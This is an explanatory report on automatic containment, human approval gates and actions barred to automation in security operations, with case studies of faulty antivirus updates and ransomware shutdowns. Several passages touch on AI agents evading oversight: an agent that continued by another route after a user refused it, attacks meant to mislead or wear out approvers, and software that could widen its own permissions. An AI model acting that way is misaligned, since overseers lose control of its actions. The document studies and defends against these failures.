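AI is making this worse. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that criminals were using attack tools built on language models, and said it had responded to numerous incidents involving them. The tools use familiar techniques on familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and against more organisations at once. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI's director publicised the bureau's Countershift programme the next day.

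CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out preapproved, tested containment actions. The FBI also advises them to identify actions that software can take by itself under predefined conditions, such as revoking stolen credentials or isolating affected systems. It recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections and leaving any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person with authority over that service.

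### Target's unused option

When the American retailer Target was breached in 2013, an automatic action that could have helped had been switched off. Thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers and 70 million other customer records in November and December. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) puts the number of affected customers at up to 110 million, the sum of the two figures, which assumes that nobody was in both groups.

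Target had bought malware detection software from FireEye, which raised alerts about the attack. The software could also delete malware as soon as it found any. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) relays a Businessweek investigation in which two people who had audited FireEye's performance said Target's security team had turned this function off. The security chief of another FireEye customer told the magazine this was not unusual. Businessweek concluded that the software could have stopped the breach without human intervention.

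Automatic deletion might not have stopped the theft. Deleting the malware would not have removed the thieves' access to the network, and they could have returned with a version that FireEye did not recognise. It is also hard to know how many legitimate files the software would have deleted from a large retailer's systems during the Christmas season. But the case shows how an approval gate can fail. The software found the attack and alerted people, but they did not act, so the detection had no effect.

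### When security software removes the wrong thing

Target's caution in 2013 would have been easy to understand because of a well-known accident three years earlier. On 21 April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. The software quarantined the file on many Windows XP computers, which then lost their network connections or kept restarting. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

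Microsoft had a similar accident on 13 January 2023. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that a Defender update changed the behavior of a rule meant to stop Office macros (small programs inside documents) from using certain Windows functions. After the update, the rule also deleted harmless files, mostly the shortcuts people click to open programs. Customers who had not set the rule to block were unaffected.

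TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* reports that Microsoft released a corrected update a day later but that it did not restore the deleted files. Microsoft issued a script that recreated the shortcuts for 33 popular programs, and administrators had to deal with the rest. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some administrators found Microsoft's scripts troublesome and wrote their own. A service notice reposted by AppRiver (2023) shows that Microsoft was still restoring service on 20 January, a week after the deletions began.

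If the rule had moved the shortcuts into quarantine, an administrator could have restored them with one command. Because the rule deleted them, repairs took at least a week, even though the detection error lasted a day.

Like McAfee's faulty update, the Defender update of November 2025 involved the Windows program svchost.exe. According to York University, the false detections probably began around the evening of 26 November and were widespread the next day. Affected computers mainly showed repeated warnings, though some may have lost the use of their webcams. The two companies made much the same mistake, but the results were very different because their software responded differently to the false detections.

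Such mistakes are not rare. Microsoft alone had at least four between April 2025 and April 2026: the account lockouts, this update, the quarantined emails and the DigiCert certificates. In each case, one central change affected many organisations at about the same time.

The most expensive accident of this kind began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file for its security software, which crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many stayed down until someone restarted them in a special mode and deleted the file by hand. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The outage gives an idea of what a wrong containment rule could cost if it reached every customer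 at once. It isn't evidence of how often automatic containment is wrong, because the crashes came from the faulty file and not from a decision to respond to a suspected attack.

As a precaution, Microsoft first runs new attack disruption detectors in audit mode, recording what they would have done without acting, and then releases them gradually. A gradual release limits the damage only if someone notices a detector's mistakes in the first group of customers before the next group gets it.

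Most of these accidents came from software that removed or blocked things because of a single rule. Public accounts of attack disruption containing the wrong machine are much harder to find. Combining signals may prevent most errors, but the public record is a poor guide to small mistakes. A company has little reason to announce that its software locked out one accountant for an hour, whereas it can't hide millions of missing shortcuts.

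### What vendors mean by 99 per cent

Microsoft is unusual in publishing an accuracy figure for automatic containment. Its documentation puts confidence at "99% or higher", based on production data, and defines confidence as the share of detections that are correct (precision). If an action is right 99 per cent of the time and asking first would let a fifth of the avoidable loss occur, then by the threshold formula acting at once is better unless a mistake costs about 20 times what prompt action saves, so the accuracy figure alone would justify letting Defender isolate almost anything.

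Elsewhere, Microsoft claims that attack disruption acts only once Defender has "above 99.99% confidence" that there is an attack, and that it halts ransomware in three minutes on average. In 10,000 containments, 99 per cent precision would mean 100 mistakes, compared with one at 99.99 per cent. However, the higher figure may describe the model's confidence about a single incident rather than its past accuracy, which a customer needs to know when deciding whether to exempt a server.

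Even the lower figure leaves out much of what a customer would want to know. Microsoft decides which detections were correct, using machine learning, correlation with other products and its own experts. Its overview does not explain what happens to the figure when a customer disagrees. A detection can also be correct while the containment is wrong, if there is an intruder but the software disables the wrong account. Precision also does not count the attacks that Defender misses.

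Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose Defender makes 1,000 detections, 980 on laptops and 20 on servers, and all ten of its errors are on servers. Its precision is 99 per cent overall but only 50 per cent on servers. Fenigshtein's account of critical machines would be the natural place for a separate figure, but it doesn't include how many administrators Defender blocked by mistake. Fenigshtein does report that Defender stopped the attack several days earlier than before in 40 per cent of incidents, and that another 40 per cent were attacks it would previously have missed. A detector that acts on weaker signals will usually catch more attacks but also make more mistakes, so these benefits can't be judged without the number of errors.

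None of these figures measures harm to users. Locking out an intern for five minutes and locking out the on-call engineer for three hours both count as one false positive.

A single customer cannot easily check the 99 per cent claim. As with audits of closed alerts, the customer would need about 300 containments without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below 1 per cent. After 20 correct containments, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. Large security providers and Microsoft have enough cases to publish error rates for each action and type of target, and could do so.

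However, a company can measure harm in its own network. Defender logs its containment actions and the connections they block. For each action, the SOC could record whether the attack was real, whether the software chose the right target, which legitimate work it interrupted and how long the affected user waited to be released. Twenty such records would be too few to estimate the error rate well, but the SOC could learn a good deal from them about the harm an error causes.

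### Which actions to automate

The case for automatic containment is strongest for isolating ordinary workstations for a limited time when several signals agree. A mistake disrupts one person's work, an analyst can usually reverse it quickly, and acting without delay may limit an infection to one machine instead of hundreds. Microsoft chose to limit automatic isolation to workstations, which is one reason not to extend it to other machines.

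Automatically suspending an ordinary employee's account and ending its sessions also looks reasonable when there is strong evidence of a takeover. There is less evidence that the software gets this right, since Blackpoint publishes no error rate, but a mistake usually does little harm. The company needs a helpdesk that can restore the account at any hour. It also needs separate rules for the on-call engineer and for accounts that run essential software.

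Blocking one account's access to a domain controller is harder to judge. The controller keeps running, and the possible loss from an attack is so large that even moderately good evidence would justify the block. But nearly all the published evidence comes from Microsoft, and the blocked account may belong to the administrator trying to fix the problem. A company could reasonably automate the block if a second administrator, whose account the software is not allowed to block, is always available to reverse a mistake.

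None of the evidence reviewed supports isolating a payroll server or domain controller without approval. Automatically deleting files is also hard to justify when quarantining them would stop the same malware and allow recovery. All of these automatic actions depend on rules that a vendor can change overnight, so each needs a limit on how many machines or accounts it can affect before a person checks.

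The FBI suggests that a company run a simple test before switching any of this on. The company picks an essential service and an everyday task on it, such as a customer paying a bill, and lets the automatic protection take effect. It then checks that the task still works, that the software notified someone, and that the person responsible for undoing the action can do so. For the 3 a.m. attack, that person should probably be someone working at that hour rather than the manager, who is asleep.

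## Human approval

Isolating the payroll server requires a person's approval, even at 3 a.m. That approval makes the decision safer only if the approver has the authority to decide, evidence beyond the software's own report, enough time to examine it, and a real option to refuse.

The approver's authority must cover the target as well as the type of action. The evidence must show that the attack is probably real and what the action would interrupt. Approvers have a real option to refuse if refusing takes no more effort than approving, managers accept reasonable refusals, and the software stops after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an AI agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still operating within the limit.

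### Three requests that fail the test

Suppose an analyst's phone shows the message "Isolate PAYROLL-01?" with buttons to approve or deny. The analyst has no authority over servers, and the message doesn't explain the request or mention that a pay run is due. Pressing a button would record a decision that nobody had really made. One click would be a good way to approve, however, if the payroll manager had just spent ten minutes reading the server's logs.

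Approval prompts for AI agents can have the same defect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Now suppose the software wakes the manager and shows only an AI agent's summary: "Ransomware activity confirmed, business impact low." The manager has the authority, can take a few minutes and can refuse. But if the agent has mistaken the payroll server for a test machine, the summary will repeat the mistake, and the manager can judge only how convincing it sounds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, in this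 case in the payroll calendar. Attackers could also exploit such summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them out with requests.

A third message might read "PAYROLL-01 will be isolated in ten minutes unless you object." If the manager doesn't reply, the action runs, so this is an automatic action with a ten-minute delay. That might be a sensible policy, but the company shouldn't record the result as human approval.

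### SOC staff on trust and delay

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about how they expect to use language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three people who simulate attacks, and six managers or security chiefs. They proposed uses for the models, drew an ideal workflow, argued against their own design, and then rated five risks the researchers put to them.

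Two analysts disagreed about automatic response. One considered delay more dangerous than a wrong verdict and said that "if an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The other thought automated actions were too risky. The first works in a company's own SOC and the second for a provider that serves other companies. This may explain part of the difference, since a provider's mistakes lock out its customers. The first analyst's argument is sound for an accounts clerk, but not for an on-call engineer who may need access before the next day.

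In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance on the model the highest risk rating, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A SOC manager said people might find that the tool works and skip a review because that is easier, then skip another, until the model is making most of the decisions without anyone having chosen that. Participants also attributed over-reliance to time pressure, fatigue, persuasive but wrong explanations, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision.

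These opinions come from volunteers who had all used language models, and the researchers listed over-reliance as a risk. But a few participants admitted that they did not always check the model's output, which is probably credible because it is unflattering.

Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would give reviewers more to read and could worsen the fatigue that the same participants blamed for over-reliance.

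### Do analysts follow wrong advice?

The best experimental evidence about security analysts comes from Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent. Of the 167 analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved, and 52 worked without any AI. Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one that the agent had wrongly classified as harmless and one that it had wrongly classified as malicious.

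| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The gap in the last row is strong evidence of automation bias. Given the group sizes, the true gap is probably between about 12 and 46 percentage points. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of 20 points.

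The analysts had some reason to defer to the agent, because Bono had told them that its "harmless" verdicts were about 95 per cent correct and its "malicious" verdicts about 80 per cent. Deferring also made them much better at recognising harmless emails.

The second row matters most for approvals because a request to contain something rests on a "malicious" verdict. Analysts accepted about half of those false alarms whether or not they had seen the agent's opinion, so their own inaccuracy was a bigger problem than the agent's influence. If reviewers of containment requests did no better, then by the earlier cost formula, human approval would be worthwhile for the payroll server only when the chance of an attack was between about 13 and 24 per cent. Judging an email from screenshots is a different task from judging a server, so this range serves only as a warning that inaccurate reviewers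 can limit the value of approval.

Studies outside security give mixed results on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, with much weaker evidence among experts doing realistic tasks. Bono's result is an exception, since his participants were professionals judging real emails. However, their pay depended partly on speed, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

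In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examining tissue samples dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. This rate can't be compared with Bono's 46 per cent, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more common, but the resulting errors were larger. Training or selection may help people resist wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people received wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences, the odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower at the US Military Academy than among the general public.

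The effort needed to refuse a request also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A SOC that requires a written reason to refuse an action but only a tap to approve it similarly makes correcting a wrong suggestion harder than accepting it.

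According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task unaided. An approval request that links to the log entry showing the deleted backups is therefore better than one that offers three fluent paragraphs about ransomware.

### Approval fatigue

No SOC vendor covered here publishes how often analysts approve its software's requests. The closest figure comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which asks developers for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

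In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

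Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making that automatic check its default, and the testers were not risking their own code. The setting is also very different, since developers may answer dozens of prompts in a session and want the agent to finish their work, whereas a SOC manager might receive two containment requests a week and gains nothing by approving them. The results are a better guide to what would happen if a SOC required approval for every lookup and blocked address. For high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include isolating a payroll server, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

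A system that asks for approval more often can therefore be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who gets tired. As a rough example based on the testers' figures, suppose one system asks only about the ten riskiest actions in a session, which include 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. At a refusal rate of 17 per cent, the reviewer stops about 14 per cent of all dangerous actions. A second system asks about all 200 actions. If the refusal rate is 17 per cent for the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, the reviewer stops only about 8 per cent. Both systems let most of the dangerous actions through.

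Reducing the number of approval requests does not by itself make human approval an effective safeguard. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote standing rules about what an agent could do and when it had to ask saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that ran, users had approved 133.

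### Thousands of agents

Some security leaders want people to stop approving individual actions. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports their arguments from a large security conference in March 2026. Google Cloud's chief operating officer said that human approval is too slow against attacks by AI agents and put breakout time at under 30 seconds. That may be true of the fastest attacks, but the average CrowdStrike reported was 29 minutes. Vodafone's security chief said that reviewing everything will not scale, so people should be "on the loop", overseeing agents without approving each action.

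The objection about workload is hard to answer if every agent needs regular approvals. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. If 2,000 agents each made one request per eight-hour shift, and each review took five minutes, the company would need 21 people to review requests full time.

But the SOC would need that many reviewers only if its agents asked for approval of every action. If 99 per cent of the 2,000 requests concerned lookups and other actions safe enough to automate, one person could review the remaining 20 in less than two hours. The number of approvals a SOC needs depends on how many consequential actions its agents propose, and adding agents doesn't have to increase that number much. Having people monitor actions instead of approving them first would not solve the problem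 of volume, since a supervisor who can't review 2,000 requests is unlikely to notice the one bad action among 2,000 that have already run.

PayPal's security chief took a narrower position at the conference, saying the company removes human approval only where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. The faulty antivirus updates show that no detector deserves quite that much confidence, but isolating a laptop automatically doesn't require certainty.

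Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the more work a system does, the less practice its overseers get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. An analyst who hasn't investigated a server by hand for a year may have the authority to refuse a request but lack the knowledge to judge it. The position paper lists many possible remedies, including regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval. Nobody has tested the full set together, and the paper acknowledges early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

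Several of the remedies would suit a containment request. The approver could record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. The research in *Trusting the Tool* supports this as a way to reduce over-reliance. The evidence could come from systems the agent can't edit, which for the payroll server means the original log entries, the machine's owner from the inventory, and the next pay run date from the payroll calendar. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show how recoverable an action is.

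A second approver helps when a wrong action would do more damage than a delay. If two reviewers each approve action on 54 per cent of false alarms and 88 per cent of real attacks, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree reduces these shares to 29 and 77 per cent. Their mistakes won't be independent if they read the same misleading summary. The software also has to wait for the slower reviewer. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues about avoiding this delay by having at least two people approve each playbook before its release, when nobody is in a hurry.

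A SOC can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by inserting fake requests that they should refuse. A reviewer who catches only half of these has about a 3 per cent chance of catching five in a row, so even a few tests can expose a serious problem. Approving a fake request must have no effect, and the SOC should not send one during a real incident. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test with a break, rotation or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

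### Shutdowns that people ordered

People also take drastic actions, and some of the most expensive have been deliberate shutdowns during real attacks.

| Attack | Who decided | What they shut down | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | The control centre's operations supervisor | The whole pipeline | $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered, and fuel shortages |
| Marks and Spencer, April 2025 | The company, with no individual named | Online shopping and other systems | £300 million in profit before insurance, as estimated in July 2025 |
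| Co-op, April and May 2025 | The chief digital and information officer and his team | Remote access, then communication in one part of the network | £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in half a year |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August and September 2025 | The company, with no individual named | Systems that its factories depended on | £196 million in direct costs in one quarter |

Colonial's decision was the quickest. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified that an employee found a ransom note on the office network just before 5 a.m. on 7 May. The employee told the operations supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down to keep the malware from spreading to the computers that controlled it. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles were closed.

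The Colonial Pipeline supervisor had the authority and time to decide whether to shut the pipeline down, and could have refused. The evidence of an attack was clear, but nobody knew whether it had reached the pipeline's controls. Blount, the company's chief executive, told lawmakers that employees had done "what they were trained to do", according to *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days. Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response* reports that the attack affected 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel supply, raising prices and causing shortages at filling stations. Utility Dive reports that officials recovered $2.3 million of the ransom.

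Intruders got into Marks and Spencer's systems on 17 April 2025 by impersonating someone. The company noticed them late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of Easter weekend, and its crisis team met at 10 that night. The chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the company had closed systems as part of its defence, but he did not give a date when an MP asked when it had shut down its site. Online shopping stopped for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025).

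The Co-op's response combined all the approaches discussed so far. Rob Elsey, its chief digital and information officer, described it in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On Friday 25 April, malicious activity began on an employee's account about an hour after an impostor had persuaded staff to reset it. Software immediately restricted the account and alerted the security team, who were logged in within minutes. They spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and on Sunday they restricted remote access.

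The following Thursday, malware inside the network tried to contact the attackers' website. Software blocked the bad addresses it recognised, but that part of the network was contacting 4,000 websites a minute, and Elsey couldn't be sure the software recognised them all. His team stopped all communication there for about a week while they rebuilt roughly 40 important machines, including what he called "main controllers", probably domain controllers. Shops, payments and online sales kept running because they were on separate parts of the network, but food ordering ran on backup procedures for about two weeks.

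At the Co-op, software took the narrow, reversible steps immediately, and people made the decision that disrupted the business. This probably worked as well as it did because the company had rehearsed. Its general counsel said the most useful part of the preparation was settling how people would make decisions under pressure.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover announced on 2 September 2025 that it had shut down its systems to limit an attack, but did not say who gave the order. Production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the incident cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, much of it from lost output at the company and its suppliers.

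### Attack damage and containment cost

One MP suggested to the Co-op that much of the damage might in effect have been self-inflicted. The loss figures are not enough to test this, because nobody knows what the same attack would have cost without the shutdown. If the shutdown stopped ransomware from spreading, it may have saved far more than it cost.

Marks and Spencer's figures show how hard it is to isolate the cost of containment. Norman said the company lost roughly £10 million in profit for each week without online sales, so seven weeks would account for about £70 million of the £300 million. But he also said that any company whose systems intruders have successfully attacked faces weeks of rebuilding whatever it does, so much of that £70 million might have been lost even if nobody had ordered online sales to stop.

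Comparing the Co-op with Marks and Spencer doesn't show how much fast containment helps. The Co-op acted sooner after the break-in and restored its services sooner, but its network was also better divided. Marks and Spencer had a mixture of old and new systems that made it harder to stop intruders from moving around. Executives also have a reason to describe an outage as a choice. Marks and Spencer's corporate affairs director stressed the difference between taking systems down and having them taken down.

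All four attacks were real, so these losses can't be used directly as the cost of a false alarm. Shutting down healthy systems by mistake would usually cost less because there would be nothing to rebuild, though Colonial's customers would have run short of fuel either way. A company can get a better estimate by turning off one service for an hour in a drill and recording what stops. Marks and Spencer's general counsel advised making sure the business can run on pen and paper, which the drill would also test.

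### When nobody answers

If the manager sleeps through the call about the payroll server, the company needs a rule for what the software does next. The three main choices are to isolate the server anyway, wait, or take a milder, reversible step.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, recommends that an agent pause when nobody responds. That is the right default for deleting a file or closing an alert, because both can wait. During an attack, however, the intruder keeps working during the pause.

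Suppose nobody answers until the attack is over. As before, wrongly isolating the payroll server costs $200,000 and prompt isolation avoids a loss of $1 million. A milder step might block the suspicious account from the server and stop file-sharing traffic, while leaving the connection to the bank open. Assume that this prevents 60 per cent of the loss and costs $10,000 if the alarm is false. The expected costs are:

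| Chance of a real attack | Wait | Isolate the server | Take the milder step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $190,000 | $29,500 |
| 30% | $300,000 | $140,000 | $127,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $40,000 | $322,000 |

The milder step is cheapest when the chance of an attack is between about 2 and 32 per cent. Above that, isolating the server is cheapest, so waiting for a manager who never answers could be very expensive. But a company can apply this rule only if it trusts the software's estimate of that chance. The advantage of the milder step also depends on the invented figure of 60 per cent, which would be far too high if the intruder had a second account.

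Attackers can exploit either extreme. If the software always waits for approval, they can attack at night or flood the approver with other requests. If it isolates the server after ten minutes without a response, an intruder who wants the server offline can plant convincing evidence at 3 a.m. and wait. Attackers gain less from either tactic if the default is the milder step.

If the company considers the milder step safe enough to take after ten minutes without a reply, the software may as well take it immediately and request approval only for full isolation. It can call a deputy while the manager's phone is still ringing. The request should also expire. If the manager wakes at six and taps "approve", the evidence will be three hours old and the pay run may have started, so the software should check both and send a new request.

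## Actions forbidden to automation

If nobody answers the call about the payroll server, the software may take a milder step while it waits. It should be prohibited from deleting the server's backups as suspected malware, no matter how high its confidence or how long the wait.

### Who the ban applies to

A ban that applies only to software differs from an approval gate because the software can't run the command even if someone approves it. The software can recommend the action, but a person has to carry it out from their own account, which at least keeps anyone from approving it with a careless tap. If a ban applies to everyone in the organisation, not even a manager can lift it during an attack.

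A company might sort seven drastic actions like this:

| Action | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a domain controller completely | Barred | An administrator on duty may do it in an emergency |
| Disable an emergency account | Barred | Two administrators may do it together |
| Delete backups | Barred | The backup team may do it, but not during an incident |
| Change the security software's own permissions | Barred | Named administrators may do it |
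| Delete or alter evidence, including audit logs | Barred | Barred until the company no longer has to keep it |
| Override an industrial safety system | Barred | Barred to the SOC, though plant engineers may follow the plant's own bypass procedure |
| Break into an attacker's computers | Barred | Barred |

An emergency account is a spare administrator login for use when the normal ones fail. Disabling it automatically could lock out the people trying to stop an attack. Software able to widen its own permissions could get around every other ban in the table.

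The table would not suit every organisation. A retailer with a domain controller in each shop might let software isolate one, because the others can take over its logins. A firm with only one administrator can't require two administrators for an action.

Some of these bans appear in real policies. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations, so Defender will not fully isolate a domain controller by itself. Alert Logic's do-not-isolate list protects only the machines that the customer has entered. The joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners includes two rules about logs. Running agents where they cannot write to logs is a ban, but holding each deletion request until a person approves it is only an approval gate.

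Permissions can also forbid an action. Microsoft requires the Security Administrator role or higher to change which machines are exempt from automatic containment. This prevents an AI agent from editing the list only as long as nobody gives it such a role.

### The case for a fixed rule

For some actions, an outright ban on automation should do less harm than letting software decide case by case, because some mistakes are catastrophic or irreversible. Software's confidence is least reliable in unusual cases and in cases that an attacker has manipulated, which is when drastic actions tend to come up. A ban is also a fixed rule, so people can check it before an attack, which they can't do with a judgement made during one.

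Catastrophic mistakes certainly exist, such as erasing the only copy of a company's records. But failing to act can also be catastrophic, so the size of the possible mistake doesn't settle the matter. Let e be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, C the cost of a wrong action, and G the gain from a right one compared with the best alternative that the ban leaves open. The ban costs less on average when eC > (1 − e)G, which rearranges to

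e > G/(C + G)

Suppose wrongly deleting the backups costs $5 million. Deleting infected backups quickly gains almost nothing, because stored malware does no harm until someone restores it, so suppose each correct deletion saves $500. Forbidding automatic deletion is then better if more than about one in 10,000 proposed deletions is wrong.

Suppose wrongly isolating the domain controller costs $400,000. If nobody is available and the software has no milder step, isolating it during a real attack might save $3 million. A ban is then better only if more than 88 per cent of the proposals to isolate it are wrong. If a milder step and an administrator on duty would prevent most of the loss anyway, G, the saving from isolation, might fall to $100,000 and the break-even error rate to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of the ban depends on the alternatives to isolation.

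The claim about confidence is harder to assess. Software rarely has reason to isolate a domain controller, so it has little track record of doing so. Even if it had proposed this five times and been right each time, its true error rate could be as high as 45 per cent, well above the 20 per cent break-even point. An intruder who wants to stop everyone from logging in could also plant convincing evidence that the controller is compromised. But an unusual event can be easier to judge on a machine with little routine activity, which is why Defender acts on weaker signals there.

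People may do no better in these cases. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted about half of the false alarms, with or without the agent's advice. Doubts about the software's confidence therefore justify forbidding automation only if the person who takes over has better evidence or more time.

One advantage of a rule is that it can be checked in advance. A tester can order the software to isolate every domain controller in a test network and confirm that it refuses each time. But a rule covers only the actions it describes, and other actions can have much the same effect. Software forbidden to delete backups might shorten their retention period from 30 days to one, and the backup system would then delete most of them. Software forbidden to isolate a domain controller might block the controller's address at every firewall.

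Banning an outcome is safer than banning specific commands. An example is the rule "no action may leave less than 30 days of backups". Someone still has to work out which commands could break the rule, and will probably miss a few. Even so, the case for banning automated deletion of backups and logs is strong, because the damage is permanent and waiting for a person does little harm. Whether to ban automated isolation of a domain controller is much harder to judge, because waiting can do serious harm.

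### Ransomware on the domain controller

An action forbidden to automation may be the one that would save the network during a ransomware attack. Microsoft describes a case in which intruders tried to spread Akira ransomware through a small or medium-sized manufacturer.

The intruders probably got in through the company's remote-access system. When Defender detected them extracting passwords from many machines, it contained the first account they had used. They then obtained a domain administrator's credentials, possibly from machines that did not run Defender, and logged in to the domain controller. From there they mapped the network, created two more administrator accounts and tried to weaken the antivirus software on other machines through group policy, which a domain controller uses to send settings across the network.

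When the intruders tried to run the ransomware on the domain controller, Defender contained the stolen administrator account, one of the new accounts and the machine they were working from. They logged back in with the remaining account and began encrypting other machines over the network. Defender then contained that account and partially contained the domain controller. According to Microsoft, this blocked the encryption on every targeted machine that ran Defender.

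Forbidding any automated action on domain controllers would have been a serious mistake here. Defender would have had to stop the intruders one account at a time, and they had already shown that they had a spare account. A ban only on full isolation would have done less harm, since partial containment stopped the encryption on the protected machines. But Microsoft does not claim that partial containment protected machines without Defender, and full isolation might have protected them. This is also a single case, and Microsoft, which sells Defender, chose it.

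### Hiding on an exempt machine

A list of machines that automation may not isolate is useful to an intruder, who can work from one of them with less risk of being interrupted. Some exemption lists are public. On Windows servers set up to host virtual machines, Microsoft's antivirus software automatically exempts certain file types and folders from its scans. It also exempts some files in SYSVOL, the folder that domain controllers use to share settings. Microsoft publishes the names and locations, so anyone can look up where a malicious file might escape a scan.

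Exemptions from scanning are more dangerous in one respect than exemptions from containment, because a file that the antivirus software skips may raise no alert. A machine that Defender is not allowed to contain can still trigger many alerts, so a company that exempts a domain controller from isolation should keep every detector on it running.

Broad exemptions are also easy to abuse. Microsoft lets customers exempt a whole subnet, a range of neighbouring addresses, from Defender's blocking of suspicious addresses. A common size of subnet holds 254 machines. If someone exempts a subnet of that size for the sake of one old printer, an intruder who controls any machine on it benefits from the exemption.

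Keeping the list secret offers limited protection, because an intruder can learn a lot about it by watching which compromised machines the software cuts off. An intruder who takes over a Security Administrator's account can also add a machine to the list. A company can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each addition and alerting the SOC to it.

### Keeping the ban without leaving the network open

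The company can keep its ban on automatically isolating the domain controller if someone on duty has the authority to isolate it by hand. That person also needs a login that works when the domain controller is offline, which is one reason software must not disable the emergency accounts. A drill would show how long the process takes.

Meanwhile, the software can take milder steps, such as containing an account or blocking some of the domain controller's traffic. Microsoft also offers "predictive shielding", which tries to predict where an attacker will go next and restricts accounts, including those of domain administrators, before the attacker can misuse them. In the Akira case, restricting both new administrator accounts as soon as the intruders used one would have kept them from switching to the other. It would also inconvenience a legitimate contractor with a new account, but that is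 a minor problem during an attack on the domain controller.

Closer monitoring of exempt machines gives the person on duty more time. The SOC can put alerts from these machines at the front of the queue and have an analyst read even the ones with low scores. This is practical for a few domain controllers, but not for an exempt subnet of 254 machines.

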